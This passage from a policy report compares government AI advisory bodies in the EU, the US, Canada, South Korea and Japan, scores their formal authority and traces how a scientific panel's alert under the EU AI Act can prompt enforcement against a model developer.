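| Human agency and oversight | Article 14 requires that people can oversee high-risk systems |
| Technical robustness and safety | Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10 regulates training data; privacy stays mostly with older data protection law |
| Transparency | Article 13 requires instructions for those who use high-risk systems; Article 50 covers chatbots and synthetic content |
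| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10 requires checks for bias in data; the act has no general duty of fairness |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly voluntary codes of conduct under Article 95 |
| Accountability | Articles 11, 12 and 17 require documentation, logs and quality management |

Requirements that engineers can test fared best. Fairness shrank to a check on data, and environmental goals became largely optional.

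Many of these themes were older than the group. In March 2018 another of the Commission's advisory bodies, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, had published nine principles for AI that included safety, privacy, accountability and sustainability. So the expert group mainly contributed by arranging such values into requirements, with a checklist that companies could try out.

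### The dropped red lines

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, was responsible for drafting its "red lines", the uses of AI that Europe should never allow. His list included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and systems that people can no longer understand or control. Metzinger (2019) wrote in slides for the European Parliament that no non-negotiable red lines remained in the guidelines, which he called "strongly industry-dominated". The next month, in *Ethics washing made in Europe*, he called the result "ethical white-washing". He believed that industry was organising ethical debates to buy time and delay regulation.

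Other participants supported parts of his account. In AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, Ursula Pachl, who represented European consumer organisations in the group, said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure the term "red lines" was removed from the text. Bonefeld-Dahl headed DIGITALEUROPE, a lobby association whose members included Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and declined to comment. A section on the long-term risks of AI was removed as well. Häggström (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on passages that were also cut, shared his disappointment.

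Bonefeld-Dahl defended the outcome in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), calling it a "breakthrough" because members from such different backgrounds had agreed on it. Even Metzinger, in the extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, thought the compromise was the best text on the subject in the world, though he was not proud of it. Access Now, a digital rights group with a seat, took a position between the two and urged the Commission to set the red lines itself.

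*How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* reports that Access Now also received funding from technology companies, so industry money did not divide the members neatly. The Commission refused to release the experts' declarations of independence, saying they contained personal data, so outsiders could not check for conflicts of interest.

Two members described the same events, so the charge that industry representatives weakened the guidelines is fairly well supported. The charge that the exercise served to delay regulation looks weaker now. The expert group itself called for a ban on mass-scale scoring of individuals in June 2019, two months after the guidelines came out. The Commission proposed binding rules less than two years later, and Article 5 of the AI Act bans social scoring. Metzinger's other two red lines did not become law. The act exempts military systems and treats loss of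 control as a risk that the largest developers must assess and reduce.

Any judgment of the influence of the Commission's expert group would have depended on when it was made. In April 2020, two of the group's ethicists complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. A year later, the Commission cited those experts as the source of its bill.

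### The US National AI Advisory Committee

The 2021 defence act also created a permanent adviser, the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), in section 5104 of its National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act (FedScoop, 2025). The committee advises the president and the White House. NIST, the federal standards institute, administers it and lists its topics, which range from American competitiveness and the AI workforce to legal rights and the balance of federal AI funding. The Commerce Department appointed the first 27 members, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*.

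NAIAC's first annual report contained 14 objectives and 24 actions for the White House, according to NAIAC (2024). The document list from NIST (2025) includes separate recommendations on government procurement, generative AI, international cooperation and other subjects. Nobody appears to have published a count of how many of these proposals the White House took up.

NAIAC's statute gave it a firmer legal basis than most councils have, but not NSCAI's route into law. Its main reader was the president, and presidents can undo each other's orders. Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Eight days later, according to Akin's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025), NAIAC voted for ten priorities meant to start a conversation with the new administration. The first cross-cutting aim was American competitiveness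 and innovation. In October 2023 the committee had recommended a "rights-respecting approach" to managing AI risk. Competitiveness had always been part of its mandate, but the committee had clearly written the new document for the new president.

That vote is the committee's last known action. The Trump administration has since ended or suspended more than 100 federal advisory committees, according to NPR (2026), but it is unconfirmed whether NAIAC was among them. NAIAC's statute would not stop an administration from leaving the committee's seats empty. A House subcommittee held a hearing in January 2026 to prepare to renew the underlying act, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). NAIAC's level is 1 if it still meets and 0 if it does not.

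### Canada's Advisory Council

Canada has had an Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence since 2019, and its rules tie it closely to the industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED). Under ISED's *Terms of Reference of the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence*, the minister appoints the members, ISED may direct the programme of work, and ISED must approve reports before publication. Members should meet four to six times a year.

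The council met five times in 2023, according to ISED's *Meeting summaries*. The next summary is from June 2025, and ISED had posted none after that by August 2026. The department does not have to publish summaries, so the council may have held other meetings. But in the 19-month gap between summaries, the government announced a C$2.4 billion AI package and founded a safety institute, with no visible sign that it consulted the council on either. National Law Review (2025) reports that the minister refreshed the membership in March 2025.

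The council's best-documented advice failed even though the minister agreed with it. In April 2023 members discussed urging Parliament in public to pass the government's AI bill quickly, and the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, told them that the bill would allow swift regulation. But the bill still needed Parliament's approval, and it died in committee when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

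### The task force and the strategy of June 2026

In September 2025 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, appointed a separate AI Strategy Task Force and gave it 30 days. Its 28 members wrote 32 reports, which ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) summarises along with more than 11,300 public submissions. The government published the strategy itself, ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, on 4 June 2026. For BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force*, a reporter went through all 348 pages and picked out each member's main ideas. Some of these can be compared directly with the strategy (sums are in Canadian dollars):

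| Task force member's advice | What the strategy contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Bowling: expand the programme of AI research chairs | An increase from 130 chairs to nearly 200 | Adopted |
| Patrick Pichette: back national champions such as Cohere, a developer of AI models | A promise to anchor Canadian foundation models at home, with a profile of Cohere | Adopted |
| Sam Ramadori: form an AI coalition of middle powers | Expansion of an alliance that Canada and Germany launched in February 2026 | Adopted |
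| Ajay Agrawal: run five "moonshot" projects | A missions programme, starting with $200 million for health | Partly adopted |
| Michael Serbinis: create a $2 billion growth fund for AI companies | A $500 million growth fund | Partly adopted |
| Taylor Owen: extend online harms law to AI and create a Digital Safety Commission | Online safety laws, but no mention of a commission | Partly adopted |
| Daniel Debow: defer capital gains tax on money reinvested in Canadian firms | A study of ways to encourage reinvestment | Under study |
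| Mary Wells: set red lines for AI use and appoint an independent watchdog for government AI | Neither | Not adopted |
| Patrick Pichette: make pension funds put at least 5% into Canadian technology and new industries | Nothing on pension funds | Not adopted |
| David Naylor: avoid new AI agencies and structures | Several new programmes and a certification scheme | Not followed |

The government was more likely to follow advice to spend money on research, companies and infrastructure than advice to restrict what it or companies may do. When the strategy came out, CP24 (2026) likewise found little detail on how it would protect Canadians from harm.

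The comparison is weaker evidence of influence than the number of matches suggests, partly because the members never had to agree. Hemmadi (2026) reported that industry members tended to want few new rules while academics wanted legislation, and that some doubted Canada needed new rules at all. Jaxson Khan, a former official, said in BetaKit's *An insider's take on Canada's AI task force report*, "The diagnosis is often remarkably consistent, but the prescriptions are not." With 32 separate reports to choose from, ministers could find an expert to support almost any plan. NSCAI's commissioners had voted on a common list, which made selective quotation harder.

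The government also wrote the questions, including what would make Canada's AI champions "own the podium" and how much sovereign computing capacity the country would need. Members could hardly answer either without accepting that Canada should have champions and sovereign computing. ISED grouped the members by theme and put Pichette, whose firm had invested in Cohere, under "Scaling our champions and attracting investment".

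Critics noticed this at the time. The law professor Teresa Scassa told CKOM that the task force was "skewed towards industry voices". In November 2025, civil society groups and academics sent ministers an open letter, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject "National Sprint" on AI Strategy* (2025). According to Citizen Lab (2025), whose researchers signed it, the letter called the consultation a "facade for manufacturing consent for a harmful preordained agenda".

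The dates give the critics some support. The strategy relies on several commitments from the federal budget of 4 November 2025, including $1.75 billion for venture capital and a $1.7 billion plan to attract talent. The consultation ended only four days before that budget, too late for the reports to have shaped it much. Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) also notes that the strategy mixes new measures with ones already announced. Bowling's report is more likely to have influenced the larger programme of research chairs, but only if it came before that decision, and the public documents do not show whether it did.

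The task force ended with the strategy. In October 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a National Council on Artificial Intelligence, at least the fourth AI advisory council under the Liberal government, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Carney will play active role in AI advisory council* (2026). Its members include Agrawal, Pichette and Carney's former principal secretary, Thomas Pitfield. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the council will have a small staff in the Privy Council Office, the prime minister's own department, but that ministers will make policy decisions. Its access to Carney could give it more authority in practice than the older council had. Carney will also help set its agenda, which will make it harder to tell his ideas from the council's.

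### Adoption and influence

An adviser has influence when a government does something it would not have done without the advice. For any one recommendation, that is the difference between two probabilities:

influence = P(adoption with the advice) − P(adoption without it)

The number of recommendations a government adopts does not show how many decisions an advisory council changed, because the government may have already planned some of them. Suppose a minister appoints a friendly council that makes 20 recommendations. The government had already planned 12 of them, and the council persuades it to accept 2 of the other 8, so the adoption rate is 70%. A more critical council also makes 20 recommendations, but the government had planned only 4. The council persuades it to accept 4 of the other 16, so the adoption rate is 40%. Both councils persuaded the government to accept a quarter of the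 recommendations it had not already planned, but the critical council changed twice as many decisions despite its lower adoption rate.

FDD (2025), a careful annual scorecard of progress on the Solarium commission's recommendations, counts one as implemented when legislation includes it, the president issues an order or officials take "other definitive action". This is a reasonable test of adoption, but it doesn't show who caused it. For instance, Rigler credited NSCAI's concerns for the State Department's new cyberspace bureau, but the Solarium commission had also recommended one in March 2020, and in 2019 the department had told Congress of its own plan to create one.

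Advice can still make a difference when advisers and ministers agree. A minister who appoints like-minded experts may follow them on the details that the minister does not understand, as the superior does in Aghion and Tirole's model. Many members of Congress wanted to spend more on military AI before NSCAI existed, but the commission could still have decided much of what the money was for.

To separate influence from agreement, a researcher would first need to know the government's position before the advice arrived, which draft strategies, budget requests and internal memos can show. Adoption of a recommendation that ministers had opposed or never considered is much stronger evidence of influence than adoption of one that was already in a draft. If an act repeats an unusual definition or deadline from NSCAI's draft legislation, coincidence is unlikely, although staff on both sides may have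 written the text together. Interviews with officials who lost the argument are better evidence than interviews with the adviser's spokesperson, because those officials have less reason to flatter the adviser.

Canada's ISED has released both the task force reports and the public consultation data, so a researcher could check whether ideas that task force members endorsed appeared in the strategy more often than similar ideas that came only from the public. The comparison would have to exclude ideas the government had already adopted, since it chose the task force and may have chosen people who shared its plans. Excluding them would require a record of the government's plans from September 2025, before Solomon named the members, and that record is missing.

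## Councils that were written into law: South Korea and Japan

Mark Carney could add a new AI council in October 2026 because no Canadian law defined the purpose of the older ones. South Korea and Japan had advisory AI bodies that were based only on executive decisions, but in 2025 both countries enacted laws that gave a successor a permanent place in government. South Korea's president and Japan's prime minister now chair the new bodies, and ministers sit on them. This makes the bodies' authority harder to measure, because a body can move up the six-level scale just by adding members who already hold power.

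### South Korea: two presidents, two decrees and an act

President Yoon Suk Yeol launched the National AI Committee on 26 September 2024 and chaired it himself. It had 30 private experts and 10 members of ministerial rank, plus officials from the presidential office, according to Asia Business Daily's *Nation's Fate Hinges on AI... Committee as a Driving Force*. Its legal basis was a presidential decree. The president appointed the private members for two years and picked the vice-chair from among them, and the committee was to "deliberate and coordinate" AI policy, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Steering AI Policy Direction" Establishment of 'National AI Committee'*.

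On 14 December 2024 the National Assembly impeached Yoon over his declaration of martial law. Twelve days later it passed the AI Basic Act, which made his committee a statutory body. The act became law on 21 January 2025 but did not take effect until 22 January 2026, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). Legislators therefore voted for the act without knowing which president would chair the committee when it took effect.

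In the meantime, the committee still rested on a decree, so a new president could replace it with another. Lee Jae-myung, who won the presidency in June 2025, issued a decree that took effect on 4 September and repealed the rules of Yoon's committee, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Presidential Decree No. 35735 establishing National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Committee*. *'AI 컨트롤타워' 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025), by the law firm Shin & Kim, compares the old committee with its successor. The maximum number of members rose from 45 to 50, and the number of vice-chairs from one to three. One vice-chair, from the private sector, would work full time. The ministers of defence, health, environment, labour and small business joined. The decree also added three tasks: setting a long-term national strategy, coordinating AI policies and projects between ministries, and checking whether ministries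 carried them out.

At the end of December 2025, the Assembly updated the statute to match, amending the AI Basic Act before it took effect. The amendment renamed the body the National AI Strategy Committee and expanded its membership and mandate, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. The government promulgated the amendment on 20 January 2026, two days before the act came into force. English sources use several names for the committee. KLRI (2026), a state institute for legislation research, lists it as the "Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy" in the official English index of the amended act.

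A future president can no longer scrap the committee by decree, as Lee did with Yoon's, but it still spent part of its first year as a statutory body without a full-time vice-chair, the only senior member expected to work on it every day. The first vice-chair, Im Moon-young, left to run for the National Assembly, and the post stayed empty until Lee appointed Ha Jung-woo, his former AI secretary, at the end of August 2026, according to Money Today's *One Year Since Inauguration of National AI Strategy Committee* (2026).

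### What the committee may "deliberate and decide"

The act gives the committee the right to "deliberate and decide" (*simui-uigyeol*), a standard phrase in Korean administrative law for bodies that vote on a matter as well as discuss it. The list of subjects is long. Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal's *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (2025), a Vietnamese government summary of the original text, includes:

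- the national AI plan, its amendment and the analysis of its results
- strategies for research and for investment
- regulations that hold back the AI industry
- data centres and other infrastructure
- rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that can seriously affect life, safety or basic rights
- anything else the chair puts on the agenda

The committee's right to decide has its clearest legal effect on the national plan. Article 6 requires the science minister to draw up a plan every three years after hearing from other ministries and local governments. The committee must approve the plan and any changes to it that aren't minor. Since the minister can't adopt a plan without the committee's agreement, the committee meets the test for level 5 on this one document.

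On other subjects, the committee depends on ministries to carry out its decisions. Article 8 lets it send recommendations to government bodies and AI companies. If it recommends that a ministry change a law or a system, the ministry must draw up an improvement plan, according to *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), an analysis by ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology. Companies that receive recommendations do not have to draw up such a plan.

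Ministries must therefore produce a plan in response to the committee's opinion. Unlike the British government, which can reject its Climate Change Committee's advice if it gives reasons, they cannot refuse. But their duty is weaker in that the article sets no deadline and does not require them to publish anything. A ministry could comply with a plan to study the question for two years. The duty only barely meets the test for level 4, because a ministry must begin work on the committee's opinion but decides the outcome itself.

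ITIF argues that Article 8 goes too far. It says the power to dictate regulatory changes makes the committee a "de facto master regulator", and that no single body can know as much about medical AI as the health ministry, or as much about trading algorithms as the financial regulator. It therefore expects central rules to be too rigid for safe products and too weak for dangerous ones. ITIF wants the Assembly to let the committee keep its role in national strategy and its influence over spending, but remove its say over regulation.

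The worry about expertise is reasonable, but "dictate" is too strong for a duty to draw up a plan. The ministries still write and enforce the rules for their own sectors. The committee's recommendations could become orders because the president chairs it. A minister can disagree with a panel of professors with little risk, but the president appoints ministers and can dismiss them. The power ITIF attributes to the committee may really be the president's.

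The committee also lacks the power, ordinary for a regulator, to inspect companies and demand their data. Article 40 gives that power to the science ministry, which also has the power to fine. Level 3 is therefore missing from the committee's record. To find out what is inside a company's model, the committee has to ask the ministry or the company.

### The budget

The government planned to spend 10.1 trillion won on AI in 2026, up from 3.3 trillion won in 2025. ITIF expected each of the committee's eight subcommittees to help review and coordinate this budget. In September 2026, Ha counted the "planning and verification" of government AI investment among the committee's achievements.

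That is a review role, well short of control. The original act listed investment strategies among the committee's subjects, but not the budget itself. Under the constitution, the executive drafts the budget and the National Assembly passes it. ITIF nonetheless credits the committee with authority to allocate resources across government programmes, which is closer to what a committee chaired by the president can probably achieve than to what the act says. Good evidence of control would be an AI project that lost its funding after the committee's review even though the budget ministry had accepted it, or one that received funding even though the ministry had refused it. Ha's account includes no example of either.

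### The action plan

The committee's main decision so far is the Korea AI Action Plan, which shows how private experts' work can enter an official document.

The older committee, by contrast, voted on a plan the ministry had written, and its experts were there to approve it. The vote took place at the committee's third meeting, on 20 February 2025, and the plan was to buy more computing power, develop AI models and train specialists. The agenda paper, 국가인공지능위원회's *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* (2025), lists the science minister, Yoo Sang-im, as having submitted the plan and includes a request that the committee adopt it as attached.

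Lee's committee wrote more of its own plan. It set the plan's direction at its launch on 8 September 2025. Its subcommittees and task forces then held about 100 meetings and an overnight debate in three months and had a draft by November, according to the plan itself, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026). The final version of February 2026 contains 99 tasks and 326 policy recommendations. It carries the names of both the committee and the science ministry and also serves as the statutory plan for 2026 to 2028.

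The committee drafted the plan in the autumn of 2025, when the act was not yet in force and the committee still operated under Lee's decree. A committed president and a staffed secretariat were evidently enough to get experts involved in drafting without a statute. The act then turned a document that a later government could have dropped into an official three-year plan that needs the committee's vote for any major change.

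### Friction with the ministries in 2026

The committee had a council of AI officers from the ministries to settle disputes over who would handle which of the plan's 99 tasks. According to Asia Business Daily's *National AI Strategy Committee Ramps Up Activities*, the officers hold vice-ministerial rank, the president's AI secretary chairs the council, and the head of the committee's support team acts as its secretary.

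This council did not meet for about nine months after January 2026. It resumed on 2 October under a new AI secretary, Lee Hae-min, who promised that it would settle disputes between ministries and not just listen to reports, according to 김 (2026), *정부, AI 협력체계 재가동…이해민 AI수석 "부처 간 쟁점 챙길 것"*. It grew from 28 institutions to 42. The meeting received the results of the checks on the action plan for the first half of the year only in writing.

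박 (2026), in *이해민 AI수석 "부처 간 칸막이 없애야"…CAIO협의회 첫 주재*, reports that Lee Hae-min, a former Google employee and legislator, said she had seen good policies slowed by barriers between ministries. Critics of the government's policy on AI-made films, music and other content had complained of the same barriers in July, according to 홍 (2026), in *"흩어진 거버넌스·규제 중심 정책, AI 콘텐츠 육성에 발목"*. Both complaints are about slow coordination, and neither describes a ministry openly defying the committee. But coordinating the ministries was one of the three tasks that Lee Jae-myung's decree had added a year before, and a statutory mandate had not achieved it.

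The president's office may also be taking over the coordination of ministries, which the law lets the committee do. When the president filled the empty posts in August, the plan was for his office to coordinate the ministries, the committee to handle medium- and long-term strategy, and the science ministry to carry out policies, according to 장 (2026), in *[종합] "李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대*.

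The biggest coordination problem was the number of AI bills. In the 29 months since the current National Assembly first met, 477 bills had mentioned AI, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years, or more than four and a half times as many per month. On 6 November 2026 the committee responded by adopting a framework for all AI legislation at its third plenary meeting, according to 박 (2026), in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*. Under the framework, ministries should first consider amending the AI Basic Act or another existing law before proposing a new one. They should also close gaps in defence and security, keep rules predictable for businesses, and act at once when AI causes harm.

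조 (2026), in *하정우 부위원장 "AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화"*, reports that Ha told the meeting that ministries would follow this direction when they write or revise their laws. It is too early to know whether they will. The framework leaves the drafting with the ministries, which should slightly ease ITIF's fear of a master regulator. It is also limited, because members of the Assembly can introduce their own bills, and a committee under the president cannot tell them what to write.

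Ha, not the president, chaired that meeting. If ministers follow the committee's recommendations because they fear the president, then his absence weakens the committee, even though he is still legally its chair.

### Japan: experts make way for ministers

Japan's AI Strategy Council first met in May 2023, during the first wave of public interest in ChatGPT. Yutaka Matsuo, a computer scientist at the University of Tokyo, chaired a small group of researchers, business people and a lawyer. No statute established the council, and the government was free to ignore its advice, so it was at level 1.

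The council influenced the law that replaced it. A study group under it examined whether Japan needed AI legislation, and in February 2025 the two bodies recommended a law that would strengthen central leadership of AI policy and let the government look into serious cases of harm. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. The Cabinet Office gives two reasons for the act in its outline: Japan was falling behind in developing and using AI, and many citizens were worried about the technology.

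The act created the AI Strategic Headquarters. Under Articles 22 to 24 of Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), the prime minister chairs it, the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy are its deputies, and all the other ministers are members. The articles on the headquarters provide no seat for an outside expert.

Its main product is the AI basic plan. The headquarters drafts the plan under Article 20, and under Article 18 the prime minister takes it to the cabinet for a decision and publishes it without delay. Changes follow the same route. Because the headquarters and the cabinet have the same members, the ministers in effect approve their own proposal. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi presided over a meeting of the headquarters on 19 December 2025, and the cabinet adopted the first basic plan on 23 December, with more than 1 trillion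 yen of AI investment, according to TIMEWELL, a Japanese consulting company.

The procedure is still useful because a Japanese ministry that wants money or a new programme for AI now has to get the request into one document, which every other minister will see. Article 25 lets the headquarters ask ministries, local governments and public corporations for documents, opinions and explanations. The headquarters may also ask anyone else for cooperation where this is "particularly necessary".

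### Guidance without penalties

Article 16 gives Japan's government the power to investigate. The government must collect information about AI at home and abroad and analyse cases in which wrongful or inappropriate use harms people's rights. Based on its findings, it gives guidance and advice to developers, businesses that use AI and others, or takes "other necessary measures". The article assigns this work to the national government as a whole, so a ministry can do it without a decision by the headquarters, and no expert body has a role.

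The act contains no penalties, although Article 7 requires businesses to cooperate with the government's measures. Japanese officials have long used nonbinding guidance, and companies often follow it because they will need the same ministry's goodwill later. The Administrative Procedure Act forbids officials to treat anyone badly for declining to follow such guidance. A foreign AI developer with few other dealings with Japanese ministries has less reason to comply than a domestic bank or telephone company.

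Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* connects this deliberate choice with a philosophy the government calls "agile governance", which holds that fixed rules for a fast-moving technology soon go out of date and may hinder innovation. Older laws on crime, privacy and copyright still apply, with their own penalties. Article 16 falls short of level 3 on the six-level scale because a company can refuse a request for information without penalty. South Korea's act and the EU's AI Act both provide for fines.

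### What became of the expert council

The AI Strategy Council had no clear purpose after the chapter on the headquarters took effect on 1 September 2025. An expert panel attached to the headquarters took over its work, again with Matsuo as chair. The panel discussed the basic plan while officials were drafting it, so the experts remained close to the decision.

The experts' legal position hardly improved, and they are still at level 1. The act gives the headquarters a statutory footing but does not mention the panel that advises it. Article 28 leaves further matters concerning the headquarters to cabinet order, so the cabinet can change the panel's tasks or end it without asking the Diet. No article obliges ministers to consult the panel before they adopt a plan, or to explain why they rejected its advice.

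Other expert groups in Japan were set up in a similar way. The Digital Agency, which runs the government's digital services, has a board of advisers on the use of generative AI across ministries. The chairman of a government council on digital policy decided to create the board, and an expert chairs it. According to the Digital Agency's *Advanced AI Utilization Advisory Board*, it first met in September 2025 and had held six meetings by September 2026. It met more often than the full Korean committee, which held three plenaries in 14 months, although the Korean subcommittees met far more often.

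| | South Korea's committee | Japan's headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| In statute since | January 2026 | September 2025 |
| Chair | The president | The prime minister |
| Members | Ministers, presidential officials and private experts | All ministers |
| Place of outside experts | Members with a vote | A separate panel that the act does not mention |
| National AI plan | The science minister draws it up and the committee approves it | The headquarters drafts it and the cabinet approves it |
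| Hold over ministries | A ministry must plan the legal changes that the committee recommends | May request documents and explanations |
| Hold over companies | May send recommendations | May ask for cooperation |

### Did the experts gain anything?

A sceptic could argue that neither country gave authority to an advisory body, because ministers replaced the advisers and gave the resulting councils a legal basis. Japan's prime minister and South Korea's president could already adopt an AI plan, call in ministers and demand reports. On this view, the two statutes describe powers the government already had, and the high scores reflect the cabinet's authority.

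Before Japan's act, experts sat on the main AI body and advised ministers. Ministers now sit on the main body themselves, and a panel of experts below it advises them. Ministers held formal authority both before and after the act, and any real authority Matsuo's panel has comes from its expertise, as it did for the 2023 council.

South Korea is a harder case because its experts sit on the committee that votes, while the members of Matsuo's panel have no such vote. The act requires a majority of the committee's members to come from the private sector, according to Shin & Kim. If a committee of 45 had 30 private members and 15 officials, including the president, and decided by simple majority, the officials would need eight private votes to pass a plan. If 23 of the private members voted together, they could reject a plan that every minister supported.

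It is unclear whether the Korean experts could use such a majority. The president appoints them, picks the vice-chairs and decides what else goes on the agenda, so a member who wanted a second term would hesitate to lead opposition to the president. The American vaccine committee also had decisive votes, and a new health secretary needed only to replace its members. In February 2025, the Korean committee voted on a ministry's finished text, which is also what one would expect from a body that merely endorses government plans.

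The best argument for the experts' influence is that they have a fixed route to decisions, which doesn't depend on outvoting anyone or on a minister's interest in the subject. Most advisers described so far, including Canada's task force, had no guarantee that anyone would read their reports. In Korea, a national plan is due every three years, the committee must approve it, and ministries must respond when the committee recommends a change in the law. Subcommittee chairs can also meet the officials responsible. In October 2026, 13 heads of subcommittees, special committees and task forces took part in the meeting of ministries' AI officers, some through substitutes.

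Japan's experts have a similar but weaker source of influence. The government must have a basic plan, and ministers have little time to write one, so officials will probably keep asking the panel for help. Aghion and Tirole expect this kind of overload to strengthen a subordinate. But officials consult the panel by custom, and a cabinet that preferred to rely on its own officials or on a friendly company could quietly end the practice.

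Evidence that could settle the Korean question probably exists. A researcher could compare the November 2025 draft of the action plan with what the ministries had planned in the summer, before the subcommittees met, to see which of the 326 recommendations were new. Implementation reports could then show whether ministries carried out the new recommendations as readily as the ones they had already planned. If they carried out only the latter, the experts' votes would have had little effect.

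India built a similar structure without a statute. Its IT ministry's November 2025 guidelines provided for an AI Governance Group, in which ministries and regulators would coordinate AI policy, and a separate expert committee to advise it. The ministry saw no need for a new AI law at that stage and relied on existing ones. As in Japan, officials coordinate and experts advise. But no Indian act requires the government to adopt an AI plan, submit one to the group or keep the group. Without a statute, India could set up the structure faster than Japan or South Korea could pass a law, but a later government can drop it just as quickly.

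## The European Union: advice that can start an investigation

The European Union gave experts a role in enforcement, whereas South Korea and Japan gave their AI councils a role in national plans. Under the EU's AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can send the regulator a formal warning, called a qualified alert, about one company's AI model. The regulator must then decide, normally within two weeks, whether to act.

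### Four bodies under one act

Articles 64 to 68 of the AI Act cover four central bodies, of which only the AI Office enforces the law. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and uses powers formally held by the Commission to supervise developers of general-purpose AI models. These models can perform many tasks and underlie products such as chatbots.

The AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, coordinates national regulators and advises the Commission. The advisory forum includes companies, civil society groups and academics. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the forum elected one co-chair from a digital rights group and one from a Portuguese AI company, and the Board endorsed new rules giving an elected chair a two-year term.

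The scientific panel has up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. They may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), at least four-fifths must come from the EU or a few closely associated countries. The European Commission says the first 60 include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and that the members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair.

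| Body | Members | Main task | Strongest formal right | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Commission officials | Enforces the rules on general-purpose models | Uses the Commission's powers, up to withdrawal of a model | 5 |
| AI Board | One representative per member state | Coordinates national regulators | The AI Office must consult it before evaluating a model | 2 |
| Advisory forum | Companies, civil society, academics | Gives technical and practical advice | The Commission must consult it on technical rules that fill gaps in standards | 2 |
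| Scientific panel | Up to 60 independent experts | Advises on the risks and testing of models | The AI Office must decide what to do about its alerts | 4 |

The panel only just reaches level 4, because an alert obliges the AI Office to make a decision but not to open an investigation. It does not meet level 3, because it cannot demand anything from a company itself and has to ask the Commission to do so.

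### What an alert can set in motion

The panel can issue an alert on either of two suspicions, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*. One is that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The other is that a model meets the conditions for "systemic risk", which would bring its developer under stricter rules. The law presumes that a model meets them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Every alert must name a contact at the developer, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. It goes to the AI Office, which can then use four powers:

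| Power | Main conditions | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents and information | The Commission needs them to check compliance, or the panel needs them for its work | 91 |
| Evaluate the model, with access to source code if necessary | Documents were not enough to check compliance, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk | 92 |
| Request that the developer comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The step is "necessary and appropriate"; an order to reduce a risk also needs an evaluation that raised serious concern | 93 |
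| Impose a fine | The developer broke the rules, or refused information, access or a requested measure, intentionally or through negligence | 101 |

The word "request" sounds milder than it is, because a developer that ignores a request risks a fine. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the highest possible fine is

max(3% of worldwide annual turnover, €15 million)

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €100 million could owe up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover.

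The Commission can use all four powers without an alert. Article 92 mentions the alert only as a typical reason to investigate a systemic risk. The panel adds a deadline, since the AI Office could otherwise leave a worrying report unanswered indefinitely.

Article 90 of the act provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. The preamble is worded more strongly. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163* reproduces the passage, in which alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". A recital can help a court interpret an article, but it cannot make the Commission act where the article leaves it a choice.

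### One alert from start to finish

Suppose independent researchers report that Model X, which a company sells across the EU, can break into hospital networks with little human help. One member of the panel wants the panel to issue an alert. The panel regulation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), sets out the procedure. Article 7 lets members prepare an alert on their own initiative. This member won't be paid for the work, because Article 9 limits experts' fees to tasks that the AI Office has requested.

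A panel member who wants to raise an alert first needs evidence, and the developer's own test results would help. Under Article 15, only a rapporteur, the member in charge of a task, can ask the AI Office to obtain them. The Commission may appoint her as rapporteur for her alert but does not have to, so the alert can stall before the panel votes. If she is appointed, a third of the panel, or 20 of 60 members, must still authorise the request, and she must show that she cannot do the task without the test results. The AI Office then has two weeks to answer and must give reasons if it refuses.

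If the documents arrive, Article 17 lets only the rapporteur and two contributors read them, so the other 57 members would have to vote without seeing the most important evidence. Article 18 requires a majority of all members, or 31 votes. Unless the panel adopts a procedure that treats silence as consent, being absent has the same effect as voting no.

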